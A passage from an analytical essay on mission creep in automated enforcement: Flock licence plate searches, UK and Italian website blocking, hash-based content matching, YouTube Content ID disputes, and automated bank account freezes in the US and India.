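Closing federal accounts does not stop a local officer from searching on ICE's behalf, and EFF reports that some officers have lent federal agents their logins. ICE can also use the cameras through hotlists. EFF's *Are Your Local Police Using Flock Safety ALPRs to Scan for Immigrants?* (2026) explains that the FBI distributes national hotlists, including one called "Immigration Violator" that contains only ICE's entries. Some of these entries rest on warrants that ICE agents issue without a judge. Once a police force selects the list from a menu, its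 cameras check for those cars. The alerts go to the local police, who may then call ICE.

Police in Sparks list immigration enforcement as a prohibited use of their cameras, but records show that they subscribe to the ICE list. Only 13 agencies had answered EFF's records requests by June 2026, and some of those had the list switched off, so it is unclear how common this is. The Sparks case shows that keeping ICE off the platform restricts who can log in but does little to limit what the cameras are used for.

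### What the search logs contain

Flock's software logs each search with the agency, the number of networks searched and the officer's stated reason. EFF has collected these logs through public records requests, and its analyses are the best evidence of how police use the network. EFF opposes the technology, but its analyses quote entries that officers wrote.

The largest sample with a stated size covers more than 12 million searches by over 3,900 agencies between December 2024 and October 2025. EFF found that more than 50 of these agencies had run hundreds of searches connected with protests. Officers often gave only the word "protest" as the reason. Some searches were meant to protect demonstrators. An officer in Wichita, Kansas, for example, ran 22 after a tip that someone planned to harm people at protests. In a review of its work that year, EFF (2025) also reported that more than 80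 agencies had used stereotyped terms for Romani people in hundreds of searches, often without mentioning any crime.

These numbers are a tiny share of all searches. Even 1,000 protest searches would be fewer than one in 10,000. But EFF could count only searches where officers wrote down what they were doing, and for about 20 percent of searches, roughly 2.4 million, the reason was a vague word such as "investigation" or "suspect". Most of those were probably ordinary police work, but there is no way to check.

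In May 2026 EFF published an analysis of more mundane uses, based on what it describes only as "millions of searches". The police force of Buford City Schools in Georgia, a district with about 6,000 pupils, ran more than 375 searches between January 2025 and March 2026 to check where families lived. These made up over half of its plate searches, and some covered more than 5,800 networks across the country. The district defended the practice, saying that its schools are popular and some parents lie about their address. EFF also found several agencies that had run searches in connection with job applications, and 26 that had used them to investigate noise, including house parties, loud exhausts and "music".

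Short log entries are easy to misread. When EFF asked the police in Davidson, North Carolina, about a search labelled "Employment Background", the chief called the label a "poor choice of words". The search concerned a possible breach of a protective order, which a background check had turned up. Police in Delhi Township, Ohio, said that their 35 school searches concerned parents they already suspected of lying on a form, which may be a felony. EFF set aside entries such as "residency" and "background check" when they could have meant something else.

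Ridgeland, Mississippi, appears in all three groups. After the city installed its cameras, the police chief told the press that they helped with cases ranging from "theft to crimes of violence". The city now has more than 50 cameras, about one for every 500 residents, and its officers have searched over 20,000 cameras because of music. The chief had compared a plate reader to an officer at the roadside with a pen and notepad. The comparison fits one camera, but no police force could post 20,000 officers and read all their notes in a few seconds.

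The purpose of Ridgeland's system has clearly grown beyond what the chief stated publicly, but it might still be within the contract, which allows any police use. This kind of growth is generally hard to judge with plate readers. New York's legislature specified the number of zones and their hours, so any increase is obvious. But when a city buys a searchable database for "solving crime", the police can greatly expand its use without exceeding what the city agreed to.

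### Joke reasons and stalking

Alajaji and Maass also examined the nonsensical reasons officers gave for searches. An officer in Lake County, Indiana, wrote "LMAO" before searching more than 19,000 cameras, and one in Oklahoma typed "ghjhghjg" to search over 83,000. *Cops Are Giving Complete Nonsense Reasons to Search Thousands of Flock Cameras* (Landymore, 2026) summarises the findings as dozens of joke entries and thousands of uninformative ones such as "test". EFF contacted the departments and found that few, if any, had seriously disciplined anyone.

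The silly entries show that for long periods nobody with the power to object was reading the reasons officers gave for their searches. They don't prove that the searches were improper. One officer wrote "robbery I don't remember the case number leave me alone", and that search probably did concern a robbery. The Institute for Justice found the same lack of review in Norfolk, Virginia, where an officer repeatedly gave the reason "la la la la" and no one noticed. Three entries, "cj", "stolen" and "inv", made up nearly a third of the city's 230,000 searches over two years.

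Some officers used the lack of supervision to track people they knew. The institute's list of misuse and errors has 197 incidents, many involving former partners. In Lufkin, Texas, a grand jury indicted an officer on 100 felony counts after the officer allegedly ran more than 10,000 searches for an ex-girlfriend and people she knew. Such searches are overreach because no department authorised them, whereas the school residency checks are mission creep because the departments knew about them and defended them. Both were easy because the only safeguard was a text box that accepted any entry.

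In late 2025 Flock began steering officers towards a drop-down menu of offences when they give a reason for a search, but TechSpot's *Records show police justified Flock license plate searches* (2026) notes that many choose "other". Have I Been Flocked?'s *Flock Tells Customers to Disable Nationwide Lookup* (2026), a post on an activist website, quotes a company email from January 2026 announcing that the logs a police force sees of other agencies' searches would no longer include officers' names, plate numbers or free-text reasons. Flock said this would protect officers and active investigations, but it also removes the information that let journalists and cities discover the immigration searches.

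### Crimes solved

Police value plate readers because the readers help them find stolen cars and suspects quickly. In December 2025, plate readers helped officers locate the body of the Brown University shooting suspect at a storage facility in New Hampshire. When a suspect drives across a state line, as in that case, a national network is far more useful than a local one.

There is much less evidence on how many crimes the cameras solve. Indianapolis Monthly cites an estimate, from a 2023 survey of Flock's customers, that the company's equipment solves 700,000 crimes a year, about 10 percent of those reported. The police forces that answered had chosen to buy the product, and the survey can't show how many of the cases they would have solved anyway. The studies of speed and red light cameras at least compared places with and without cameras. The estimate is also hard to reconcile with how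 few crimes police solve. If they solve one reported crime in five, Flock would have to be responsible for half of all solved crimes, which seems plausible only if "solves" includes any case in which an officer looked up a plate.

### Cancelled contracts and limits on sharing

State laws on sharing have had mixed results, and in both California and Virginia they depended on someone checking the settings. California's law did not keep Santa Cruz's records out of the national network, because city officials didn't know what their system was sharing. Have I Been Flocked? reports that the state's attorney general sued the city of El Cajon in October 2025 for sharing plate data with agencies outside California. Virginia's law limiting the sharing of plate data took effect in July 2025. A year later, Henrico County reviewed its own system, found that fire marshals had access that state law prohibits,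 and revoked that access.

Flock now blocks searches for terms related to civil immigration or reproductive healthcare in states that forbid such searches. This filter stops officers who describe their search honestly. Susie O'Hara, a member of the Santa Cruz council, worried that others would pick a more acceptable reason from the menu.

Cities can also stop using the cameras. Michigan Public reported that at least 30 localities had switched off their Flock cameras or cancelled their contracts between the start of 2025 and February 2026. That is under 1 percent of the number of police agencies Flock serves, and the company says new customers far outnumber departing ones. The movement to drop Flock has since grown, and Stanley (2026), in *Beware of Other License Plate Surveillance Companies Besides Flock*, calls it a "nationwide rebellion".

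Flagstaff, Arizona, restricted its system before cancelling it. Its police took the city's records out of the national and statewide searches, shared them with only two local agencies, and kept them for 14 days instead of 30. These changes reduced the system's coverage, users and duration, and met most of the specific complaints. Residents still objected, and the council cancelled the contract for its 36 cameras. The mayor, Becky Daggett, had hoped the limits would be enough but concluded that people no longer trusted Flock. Santa Cruz voted in January 2026 to stop using Flock, less than two years after it started. O'Hara cited the company's repeated mistakes and an ICE agent's killing of a woman in Minneapolis as reasons.

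Misuse has ended some programmes faster than policy debate has. Lufkin's police disabled all their cameras after the stalking case. Chandler, Arizona, cancelled its contract after a police employee allegedly misused the data. Pflugerville, Texas, shut down and covered its cameras when a resident's records request revealed that hundreds of outside agencies had unauthorised access.

Cancelling a contract may not end the surveillance. TechSpot reports that after one Californian city cancelled its contract and removed the cameras, it found that Flock had put some of them back without permission. Stanley, of the American Civil Liberties Union, warns that cities that replace Flock with a competitor may get much the same surveillance. A city that leaves Flock also protects its residents only within its own limits, because their cars go back into the database when they drive past a camera in the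 next town.

### The courts

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution bars unreasonable searches, and police usually need a warrant to see where someone's phone has been. Courts have almost always held that looking up a car in a plate database is not a search under the amendment, so it needs no warrant. Sara Hill, a federal judge in Oklahoma, disagreed on October 1, 2026.

Constantin (2026), in *US judge rules a warrantless Flock search was unconstitutional*, describes *United States v. Kyle*. A sheriff's deputy near Tulsa looked up a car in a licence plate database only because it had California plates. *Reason*, a libertarian magazine, points out that the deputy entered "traffic violation" and "investigation" as grounds for the search before seeing any violation or having anything to investigate. The search returned more than 50 records of the car's movements over a month, including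 a short trip to the California border. The deputy then stopped the car for following another too closely and, after giving a warning, held the driver until a police dog arrived. Officers searched the car and arrested the driver, whom prosecutors charged with possessing methamphetamine with intent to distribute it. Judge Hill ruled that both the database search and the extended stop were unconstitutional, and excluded the resulting evidence.

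Hill relied on two Supreme Court decisions, one from 2018 on mobile phone location records and one from 2026 on Google's Location History. In both, the court found that obtaining the data was a search. Judges who allow plate searches have instead relied on a 1983 Supreme Court case in which police used a hidden radio beeper to help them follow a car.

In late November a federal judge in Alabama, Bill Lewis, rejected Hill's reasoning. Lewis wrote that a plate reader gives only a "snapshot" of a car at one moment on a public road, and only if the driver happens to pass a camera. Both judges have a point. Fifty records in a month is fewer than two a day, which is far from constant tracking, but those records were enough to reconstruct a trip across several states. A search reveals more when the car has passed more cameras, so searches under the same legal rule become more intrusive as the network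 grows.

Hill took that growth into account and warned of a future in which no vehicle's movements would escape recording. Lewis wrote that the court "may not speculate about what the future may hold for Flock's capabilities". Judges normally decide only the case at hand, but if every court judges the network at its present size and relies on precedents from when it was smaller, no court ever considers the whole expansion. Swedish lawmakers similarly reused an old assessment of telephone metadata for mobile phones.

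On October 2, the day after Hill's ruling, a California state judge dismissed a suit arguing that San Jose's network of nearly 500 cameras violates the state constitution. EFF, which represents the plaintiffs with the ACLU of Northern California, said it would appeal (Nishar and Crocker, 2026, *As Federal Court Rules ALPRs are Mass Surveillance, EFF Gets Disappointing Ruling*). Hill's ruling does not bind other courts, and Flock expects a higher court to overturn it. Neither the Supreme Court nor the federal appeals court that covers Oklahoma has decided whether police need a warrant to search a plate database.

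## Automated blocking and removal of online content

British judges helped expand internet filtering by ordering it. Their role was more direct than that of American judges, who have mostly had to decide whether police may keep using plate readers as they already do.

Much of the automated blocking of online content relies on two techniques. An internet provider can stop its customers from reaching a website, and a platform such as Facebook can compare each upload with a database of known files. Both worked against images of child sexual abuse, and other people then found further uses for them.

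### Cleanfeed and the Newzbin2 order

BT, Britain's largest internet provider, launched a filter called Cleanfeed in 2004 to block pages on a list kept by the Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that looks for child abuse images online. The High Court of Justice's *Cartier International AG & Ors v British Sky Broadcasting Ltd & Ors* (2014) describes how it works. The foundation updates its list twice a day and sends providers an encrypted copy. When a BT customer requests a page, Cleanfeed first checks the server's numerical address, or IP address. If nothing on that server is listed, the request goes through. Otherwise, a second system reads the full web address and stops the request only if the page is on the list. This second check avoids blocking the many unrelated websites that can share one IP address.

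Since 2003 the High Court had been able to grant an injunction against a service provider that knew people were using its service to infringe copyright, but film studios did not successfully use this power to block a site until 2011. The site was Newzbin2, which helped paying members find pirated films. The studios had won a case against its predecessor, which closed and soon reappeared abroad under new owners. *NewzBin2* (Meale, 2011) reports that the studios asked the court to make BT block the site with the system it used against child abuse images.

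The judge, Richard Arnold, agreed in July 2011. Cleanfeed made it hard for BT to claim that it could not do what the studios wanted. According to a digest of *Twentieth Century Fox Film Corp and Others v British Telecommunications Plc*, BT "had proclaimed its ability to prevent other abuse of its systems" and could not now deny it.

The reach of the copyright order depended on where BT had installed Cleanfeed, its child protection filter. The studios' draft, printed in SCL's *Online Copyright Infringement* (2011), already named the filter. The final version, in SCL's *Newzbin Block* (2011), covered customers "to whose internet service the system known as Cleanfeed is applied", and using Cleanfeed was enough for BT to comply. BT had wanted to leave out services on which the filter was optional, but Casemine's *Twentieth Century Fox Film Corporation & Ors v. British Telecommunications Plc*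 records that Arnold included them.

BT warned that a flood of similar requests would follow, but Arnold thought the expense would make copyright owners concentrate on the worst sites. The court's ruling relied on an older power to block websites. Six days later, the government announced that it would not bring into force separate blocking powers that Parliament had passed in 2010.

### From copyright to trade marks

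By October 2014 the High Court had ordered blocks on 41 websites at the request of film studios, record companies and the Premier League, and applications for another 36 were pending. Arnold did not consider this a flood, which is a fair view given that the orders spanned three years and the country had tens of millions of internet users. But copyright owners had filed the 36 pending requests in about a month, and granting them would nearly double the total.

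The orders also covered more than the number of websites suggests. Pirate sites move to new addresses to escape a block, so each order let the copyright owner send the providers further addresses to block without going back to court. The providers relied entirely on the owners to get these right. In August 2013, BT and Virgin blocked the website of the *Radio Times*, a television listings magazine, for four days, apparently after a mistaken notice from the Premier League.

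In the 2014 case, Richemont, which owns the Cartier and Montblanc brands, asked the court to make the five main providers block six sites selling counterfeit watches, jewellery and pens. Parliament had never passed a blocking law for trade marks, so Arnold relied on the court's general power to grant an injunction whenever it is "just and convenient". The existing filters again helped the applicant on cost. Arnold noted that "the ISPs already have the requisite technology at their disposal", much of it bought to block child abuse images or to provide parental controls, and that one more order would cost each provider little.

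Existing technology only partly explains why blocking spread to copyright. Sky built a separate system in 2011 just for copyright orders. TalkTalk kept its child abuse filter for child abuse material and carried out the copyright orders with equipment it had bought for parental controls. A provider with no filter might still have had to buy one, although it could have argued more strongly that the order was too expensive.

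Richemont wanted the court to consider only the six sites it had picked. Arnold refused, writing that "the impact of one order cannot be judged in isolation" from other orders already made or likely to follow. The comparison worried him, though the Alabama judge declined to make it for plate readers. Richemont had found about 239,000 suspect sites and confirmed about 46,000 as infringing, and nothing distinguished the six from the rest. The busiest of the six ranked below five millionth in the world for traffic. If Richemont had them blocked, shoppers could easily go to others.

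Arnold granted the order "after some hesitation" but added a sunset clause, provisionally set at two years. The copyright orders had no end date. Judged by comparing the whole system with the one people first accepted, Cartier is closer to open expansion than to creep, because the judge considered where the orders had started and where they might lead. However, the people who accepted Cleanfeed in 2004 had accepted a filter for child abuse images, and nobody asked them about wider blocking.

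The blocks' effect on piracy is less clear than their effect on visits. Arnold concluded that they had been "reasonably effective" at cutting British traffic to the blocked sites, mainly by putting off casual users. A Dutch study found no lasting fall in the number of people downloading illegally after providers there blocked the Pirate Bay. Arnold criticised its reliance on people's memories of their own downloads, and pointed out that downloading might have grown faster without the block.

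### The bill for blocking

Arnold had made the providers pay for carrying out the orders, reasoning that BT profited from a service that people used to infringe copyright. In June 2018 the UK Supreme Court unanimously overturned this part of the Cartier decision. *Cartier International AG and others v British Telecommunications Plc and another* (2018) explains that the providers had done nothing unlawful, and that English law ordinarily entitles an innocent party to recover what it spends on helping someone else enforce their rights. Companies seek blocking orders in their own commercial interest, so they should pay the providers' reasonable costs. The providers still had to pay for the original court case because they had chosen to fight it as a test case.

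The ruling made blocking more expensive for applicants, but not prohibitively so. An unopposed application already cost the film studios around £14,000 per website, plus about £3,600 a year to track the site's movements. BT had estimated in 2011 that carrying out an order would cost it £5,000, and each update £100. The legal costs probably deterred applicants more than the cost of carrying out orders. At £14,000 each, blocking all 46,000 of Richemont's confirmed sites would cost over £600 million, though a company could reduce that by combining many sites in one application.

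### Italy's 30-minute deadline

A court order that takes months comes too late to stop an illegal stream of a football match. Italy therefore passed a law in 2023 that lets copyright owners report piracy to the communications regulator, AGCOM, through Piracy Shield, an online platform that launched in February 2024. According to *90th Minute*, by Sommese, Sperotto and colleagues, copyright owners enter the domain names and IP addresses that they believe carry pirated broadcasts, and internet providers must block them within 30 minutes.

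A deadline this short leaves hardly any time to check whether a listed address also serves someone else. Arnold's 2017 order gave the Premier League fast blocking in Britain too, but the blocks applied only during matches and the order expired at the end of the season. Piracy Shield had no comparable limit. A talk at the IETF, an internet standards body, criticised it for having no clear expiry or review of blocks and no public list of them.

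The system soon covered more services. EuroISPA's *Piracy Shield* (2025), from a trade body for internet providers, describes the system's main purpose as stopping piracy of live sport and notes that the government amended the law in August 2024. Viewers could get round the blocks with a virtual private network (VPN), which sends their traffic through another company's servers, or a public DNS service, which looks up a domain name's IP address. PPC Land's *Cloudflare faces €14.2 million fine from Italian regulator over piracy enforcement* reports that AGCOM called on VPN providers, public DNS providers and search engines to join the platform in October 2024. The obligations also apply to companies abroad. Internet providers that suspect illegal activity by a user must also report it to the police, and failing to do so can lead to a year in prison.

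The platform has also come to cover more kinds of content. The 2023 law allowed urgent blocking for film premieres and other entertainment as well as sport, but AGCOM at first used the platform only for live sport. It extended the fast procedure to the other categories in 2025. The platform's purpose therefore grew considerably in practice, although the statute already allowed the wider use.

That same October, Piracy Shield blocked a domain that Google Drive uses to deliver files, and people across Italy could not download their documents for several hours. The mistake was obvious almost at once because so many people use Google Drive. Small websites stayed blocked for much longer. Vitale's *Piracy Shield, la commissaria AGCOM smonta i numeri* (2026) reports a study that found 510 legitimate sites blocked for an average of 320 days. Sommese and colleagues had to reconstruct the blocks from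 outside because the list was secret. APNIC's summary of their research, *An Italian case study* (2025), attributes much of the damage to blocking whole IP addresses that several websites share. BT's 2004 filter had avoided this problem with its second stage. The researchers recommend blocking domain names first, setting time limits and making it easier to get a wrongful block lifted.

AGCOM has defended Piracy Shield by citing how much it blocks. Neowin's *Italy hits Cloudflare with €14 million fine over Piracy Shield non-compliance* reported a total of over 65,000 domain names and around 14,000 IP addresses in early 2026. Zazoom's *Piracy Shield come è cambiata la lotta alla pirateria online in Italia* (2026) put it at more than 121,000 domains and 20,000 IP addresses by October. AGCOM commissioner Elisa Giomi has publicly disputed the official figures. Even accurate totals would be weak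 evidence of success, because a pirate who moves to ten new domains adds ten to the count.

A survey for FAPAV, the Italian film and television industry's anti-piracy group, is better evidence. Pekic (2026), in *Italy*, reports that 37 percent of the population pirated films, television or sport in 2025, that piracy had fallen since 2023, and that 70 percent of adults considered tools like Piracy Shield effective. People had also become more aware of the fines for viewers, and the survey can't separate the effect of the fines from that of blocking. Like the Dutch study, it relies on people admitting to piracy, and they may admit to less when they think they could be caught.

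The main legal challenge comes from Cloudflare, an American company whose network carries traffic for a large share of the world's websites. AGCOM fined it about €14.2 million for refusing to carry out the blocks, with Giomi casting the only vote against. Cloudflare argued that the regulator had ordered it to disable thousands of addresses without checking the reports, and that a private body, Italy's top football league, had developed the platform. Cloudflare's *Standing up for the open Internet* adds that the European Commission sent a letter in June 2025 criticising the system's lack of oversight. On June 24, 2026, a court in Rome nevertheless upheld the blocking order and the fine, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Administrative court dismissed Cloudflare's appeal and confirmed EUR 14.25 million fine*. Punto Informatico's *Prima vittoria di AGCOM* reports that Cloudflare planned to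 appeal to the Council of State, Italy's highest administrative court.

### Matching files by their hashes

Blocking a website doesn't stop someone from uploading a forbidden picture to a lawful one. Platforms look for these pictures using hashes, which are short fingerprints that software computes from files. Identical files always have the same hash. But changing a single pixel completely changes an ordinary hash, so anyone could escape detection by cropping a picture slightly.

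Perceptual hashes give similar pictures similar fingerprints. A simple version shrinks a picture to a grid of eight by eight grey squares and writes a string of 64 digits, with a 1 for each square brighter than the average and a 0 for each of the others. To compare two pictures, the software counts the positions where their strings differ and reports a match if the count is below a threshold, such as six. A higher threshold catches more altered copies, but also more innocent pictures that happen to look alike.

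In 2009, Microsoft and the computer scientist Hany Farid developed PhotoDNA, a much more refined version. An analyst examines an image once and adds its hash to a database. Platforms can then find copies without keeping the image itself, and investigators do not have to view the same abuse repeatedly.

Even very small error rates matter at this scale. Suppose a platform receives a billion pictures a day, of which 500 are copies of known abuse images, and its software wrongly matches one innocent picture in a million. The software will report about 1,500 matches a day, two thirds of them wrong. The platform therefore has to have a person check each match before anyone calls the police, or set a threshold strict enough to make false matches far rarer.

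When a match is correct, however, there is little left to decide, because an image of child sexual abuse is illegal in almost any setting, whoever posts it and whatever they write underneath. The software can only establish that two files show the same thing, but for this material that is nearly enough. The remaining judgement is what to put on the list. In December 2008 the Internet Watch Foundation listed a Wikipedia article because it showed a 1976 album cover with a naked girl on it. British providers blocked the article, and the foundation reversed its decision after four days, partly because the picture had been widely available for so long.

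### Terrorist videos and intimate images

In December 2016 Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube announced a shared database of hashes for terrorist images and videos. The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, which they founded in 2017, now runs it. Each member decides what to do about a match. At first the database mainly covered material from groups on a United Nations sanctions list, such as Islamic State and al-Qaeda, so the companies had an outside standard for which groups to include.

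That standard failed in March 2019, when a white supremacist who belonged to no listed group killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and streamed the attack on Facebook. Facebook removed 1.5 million copies of the video in the first 24 hours, blocking 1.2 million of them at upload. Members began to share hashes of videos that attackers make of their own attacks, whatever their ideology, and in 2021 the forum announced that it would add material such as attackers' manifestos.

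Few people would want a massacre video left out of the database because of the killer's affiliation, so the case for this growth is strong. But a match is no longer enough to justify removing a video, as it is with child abuse material. A recruiter may post an execution video to win followers, while a journalist posts the same footage to report the killing and a human rights group posts it to preserve evidence of a war crime. All three files can have the same hash. Outsiders can't inspect the database, so they have little way of finding out how often it flags journalists' posts.

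Platforms have also extended hashing to intimate images shared without the subject's consent. Facebook tested the idea in Australia in 2017. StopNCII, which a British charity launched in 2021, computes the hash on the victim's own phone or computer and passes only the hash to participating platforms, so the victim doesn't have to send the picture to strangers. Most people would welcome this change of purpose, and the victim, who knows whether there was consent, starts the process.

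The software cannot determine from the file whether an intimate picture is lawful, because posting the same file can be legal on one account and a crime on another. It also cannot detect when someone falsely claims to be the person in a picture, or reports a lawful picture they want removed.

The US Take It Down Act, which became law on May 19, 2025, gives such reports legal force. It criminalizes publishing intimate images without consent, including realistic fakes made with AI, and it gave platforms a year to set up a removal process. Since May 2026, platforms have had to remove an image within 48 hours of receiving a valid request and make reasonable efforts to find and remove known identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission enforces this removal requirement. The act doesn't require platforms to use hashes, but they are the obvious way to find copies.

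Even 48 hours is a long time for a victim whose picture is spreading, but it gives a platform little time to assess a doubtful request. The act also makes removal the safer choice, because a platform that removes a lawful image in good faith is protected from liability, while one that wrongly leaves an image up may face enforcement by the commission. Unlike American copyright law, the act gives the person who posted the image no formal way to have it restored. The number of lawful images removed as a result will depend largely on how carefully platforms read the requests.

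### What YouTube's dispute figures measure

YouTube has matched uploads against copyrighted works since 2007, two years before PhotoDNA, so copyright matching did not grow out of the fight against child abuse. YouTube's system, Content ID, is worth examining because the company publishes figures on disputes.

Film studios and record labels give YouTube copies of their works, and its Content ID system compares the fingerprint of each new video with the fingerprints of those works. If part of a video matches, the system makes a claim on the owner's behalf. The owner chooses in advance whether a claim blocks the video, collects its advertising income or only tracks how many people watch it, and most choose to collect the income.

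Whether a use infringes copyright depends heavily on context. A reviewer may be entitled to show a clip from a film, a wedding video may use a licensed song, and two pianists who play the same Chopin prelude can sound nearly identical even though the composition is in the public domain. Content ID detects the similarity in all these cases but can't determine whether the use is lawful.

YouTube's Content ID made about 722 million copyright claims in the first half of 2021, over 99 percent of them automatically, according to the company's first copyright transparency report. The yearly total has since passed two billion. Uploaders disputed about 3.7 million of the 722 million claims, or 0.5 percent, and won 60 percent of those disputes. YouTube presents the low dispute rate as a sign that the system is accurate.

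YouTube's Content ID may well be accurate, but the dispute rate can't show that, because an uploader who receives a wrong claim often has good reason not to dispute it. The video may earn only a few cents a month. The uploader may not notice the claim or understand the law. The claimant is the first to review a dispute, and an uploader who persists risks a formal takedown notice and a "strike" against the channel, which can be closed after three strikes. New York drivers who pay a doubtful $50 ticket make much the same calculation, with less at stake.

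YouTube's published figures set a rough minimum for the error rate. Uploaders won about 2.2 million disputes, or 0.3 percent of all claims. That would be the error rate if everyone who received a wrong claim had disputed it and won. If only one in ten did, about 22 million claims were wrong, or 3 percent. If one in fifty did, the rate was about 15 percent. The published figures are consistent with all three rates.

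The 60 percent figure reflects what uploaders and claimants were willing to pursue as well as who was right. An uploader wins by default if the claimant doesn't respond within 30 days, and some claimants may let a valid claim go because it isn't worth the trouble. Other claimants reject disputes that a court would have upheld.

A random sample would avoid all these problems. If independent reviewers checked 1,000 randomly chosen claims, disputed or not, they would find about 30 wrong claims if the error rate were 3 percent and about three if it were 0.3 percent.

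## Automated fraud freezes on bank accounts and benefit cards

A wrongful fraud freeze can leave someone unable to pay the rent, while a wrong copyright claim usually costs an uploader some advertising income. The freeze also takes effect before the person can object.

### How a freeze works and who bears its costs

A bank's software scores a payment or claim by how closely it resembles known fraud, and if the score is high enough, the bank freezes the account, stopping money from leaving it. The bank also freezes an account when a victim's theft report leads to it and the police ask the bank to act. In both cases, the customer loses access at once, and any investigation comes later.

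Freezing an account before investigating makes sense because a thief can empty it long before an investigation ends. But the two possible mistakes harm different people. A bank that misses a fraud often has to refund the money, and a benefits agency that pays a false claim may never get it back. When a bank freezes an innocent customer's account, it has to handle some phone calls and may lose the customer, while the customer goes without the money and pays the late fees.

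Suppose a missed fraud costs a bank $1,000 and a wrongful freeze costs it $20 in staff time. The bank saves money by freezing any account with more than about a 2 percent chance of fraud, because 20 ÷ (20 + 1,000) is 0.0196. About 49 in 50 accounts at this threshold belong to innocent customers. If each wrongful freeze also cost the customer $300 and the bank had to count that loss as its own, the threshold would rise to about 24 percent.

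A freeze does most of its good in the first hours, while the harm to an innocent customer grows every day it lasts. The need for speed is therefore a good reason to freeze before investigating, but it doesn't justify a slow investigation afterwards.

### Bank of America's fraud filter

During the pandemic, Bank of America paid unemployment benefits for 12 states onto prepaid debit cards. It had held an exclusive contract with California since 2011, according to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's press release *Federal Regulators Fine Bank of America $225 Million*. When a cardholder reports a payment they did not make, US law requires the bank to investigate in good faith, normally within ten business days, or within 45 to 90 days if it credits the money in the meantime. Bank of America also promised cardholders "zero liability" for unauthorised payments they reported within a reasonable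 time, so it had to cover the loss if it accepted a claim.

The CFPB's *Consent Order* (2022) describes how the bank stopped investigating many of these claims. Until late September 2020, its staff might compare the place of a transaction with the cardholder's address, look at footage from a cash machine or contact the cardholder. Reports of stolen benefits surged that summer. PYMNTS's *CFPB Fines Bank of America $100M Over Alleged Unlawful Account Freezing* notes that some were false claims filed by criminals who had already obtained benefits and wanted more. The bank had good reason to be suspicious, but it acknowledged in an internal presentation in September that identifying the fraudulent claims would take a detailed review of individual accounts, "which given the volume, is unmanageable".

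On September 28 the bank began running the claims through an automated filter instead. If a claim met any of three indicators, the bank denied it without further investigation and froze the claimant's account. The claimant could not withdraw the benefits already in the account, and the bank refused to accept new ones. Someone who reported a theft could therefore lose the stolen money and also lose access to the money left on the card.

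The bank also applied the filter to more than 11,000 claims that Californians had made between April and September 2020, and took back the money it had already credited. Until at least December 2021, it corrected these reversals only for people who asked.

The CFPB found that the bank had relied solely on the filter to deny claims from more than 100,000 cardholders. The agency counted about 188,000 denied claims from people it considered wrongly refused. It did not publish how many claims the bank had denied correctly, so the filter's error rate is unknown, as it is for YouTube's Content ID.

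### How cardholders could contest a freeze

Until March 2021, the bank's denial letters to Californians did not mention that it had also frozen their accounts. From December 2020 it sent a second letter about the freeze several days after imposing it, but some people never received one. Cardholders could report a stolen payment only by phone, and in the autumn of 2020 the average wait for the claims department was over an hour. Some agents wrongly told callers that the state had ordered the freeze.

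To unfreeze an account, Californians generally had to prove their identity again to the state's Employment Development Department, not to the bank. In July 2020 the department had about 1,400 staff to handle an average of 6.7 million calls a week. In August it answered and resolved 1 percent of its calls. Bank of America had met with the department dozens of times that summer but did not mention the filter before introducing it. The bank made exceptions only for hardship complaints that reached its executives through a politician, a lawyer, a legal aid group or the media.

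Cardholders went weeks, and in some cases months, without their benefits. Some missed phone and utility payments, and others faced eviction, foreclosure or car repossession.

On March 18, 2021, the bank began to block cards instead of freezing accounts. A blocked card was also unusable, but its holder could restore it by verifying their identity directly with the bank. The bank continued to deny claims based on the filter alone until June 8.

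### Fines and compensation

In July 2022 the CFPB fined the bank $100 million. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, 2022), which supervises national banks, fined it another $125 million. The bank agreed to the CFPB's order without admitting or denying the findings.

The fines went to the government, and the bank had to compensate cardholders separately. The CFPB required the bank to repay the claims it had wrongly denied and to add a lump sum for the harm of losing access to the account. People with larger losses could apply for more through an individual review. *Bank of America, N.A*, the CFPB's page on the case, puts the harm at hundreds of millions of dollars.

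The CFPB also barred the bank from denying a benefit cardholder's claim or freezing the account solely because of an automated filter. The bank must let Californians verify their identity at its branches. RegReport's *Actions BofA must take over botching of unemployment benefits card program detailed* (2022) explains that the OCC's order required a committee to oversee the benefit cards.

The orders came 13 months after the bank stopped relying on the filter, too late to help people while their accounts were frozen. They may still discourage other banks from relying on a filter in the same way. The combined fines come to about $1,200 for each wrongly denied claim, though they also cover other failings. If a bank expected to pay that much for a wrongful freeze instead of $20, the threshold in the earlier example would rise from 2 percent to about 55 percent. A bank that didn't expect regulators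 to act would have no reason to raise it.

### India's account freezes

In India, a freeze often starts with a complaint to the National Cyber Crime Reporting Portal. The police or the portal then alert the banks that received the money. A bank can place a lien on the disputed sum, which leaves the rest of the account usable, or impose a debit freeze, which stops all withdrawals. *Standard Operating Procedure (SOP) for Financial Institutions to LEA* (2024), from the home ministry's Indian Cyber Crime Coordination Centre (I4C), requires a law enforcement agency to state in its request to a bank which of the two it wants and, for a lien, the amount.

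Court cases show that freezes often covered far more than the disputed sum. *MP High Court Issues Guidelines Against Mechanical Freezing Of Entire Bank Accounts* (Pahwa, 2026) reports a case from Madhya Pradesh in which accounts holding ₹25 million of legitimate funds were frozen over a suspected ₹980, or roughly $10. In a group of cases from Rajasthan, some of the disputed sums were below ₹100, according to *Rajasthan High Court lays down rules to prevent indiscriminate freezing* (Thyagarajan). Several diamond firms in Surat also lost access to their accounts without warning (Indian Jeweller, 2026).

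Sums this small are easier to understand when police follow stolen money past the first recipient. Suppose a scammer steals ₹100,000 and each account passes everything it receives to five others in equal parts. The first account receives ₹100,000, the next five receive ₹20,000 each, the next 25 receive ₹4,000 each, and the next 125 receive ₹800 each. Following the money that far means acting against 156 accounts instead of one. The later accounts are also more likely to belong to shopkeepers or others who were paid for something legitimate.

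Liens on the last 125 accounts would hold a total of ₹100,000, the amount stolen. But if each account also contains ₹50,000 of its owner's money, freezing the accounts entirely would lock up another ₹6.25 million. Extending enforcement to more accounts and freezing them entirely does much more harm than either change would alone.

The system's purpose may also have expanded. In one case before the Delhi High Court (2026), a man received ₹20,000 for visa services and fell out with the customer over the transaction. His accounts were frozen after the customer complained to the portal. This may have been fraud or an ordinary dispute over a service. The court ruled that an indefinite freeze without any inquiry was unlawful.

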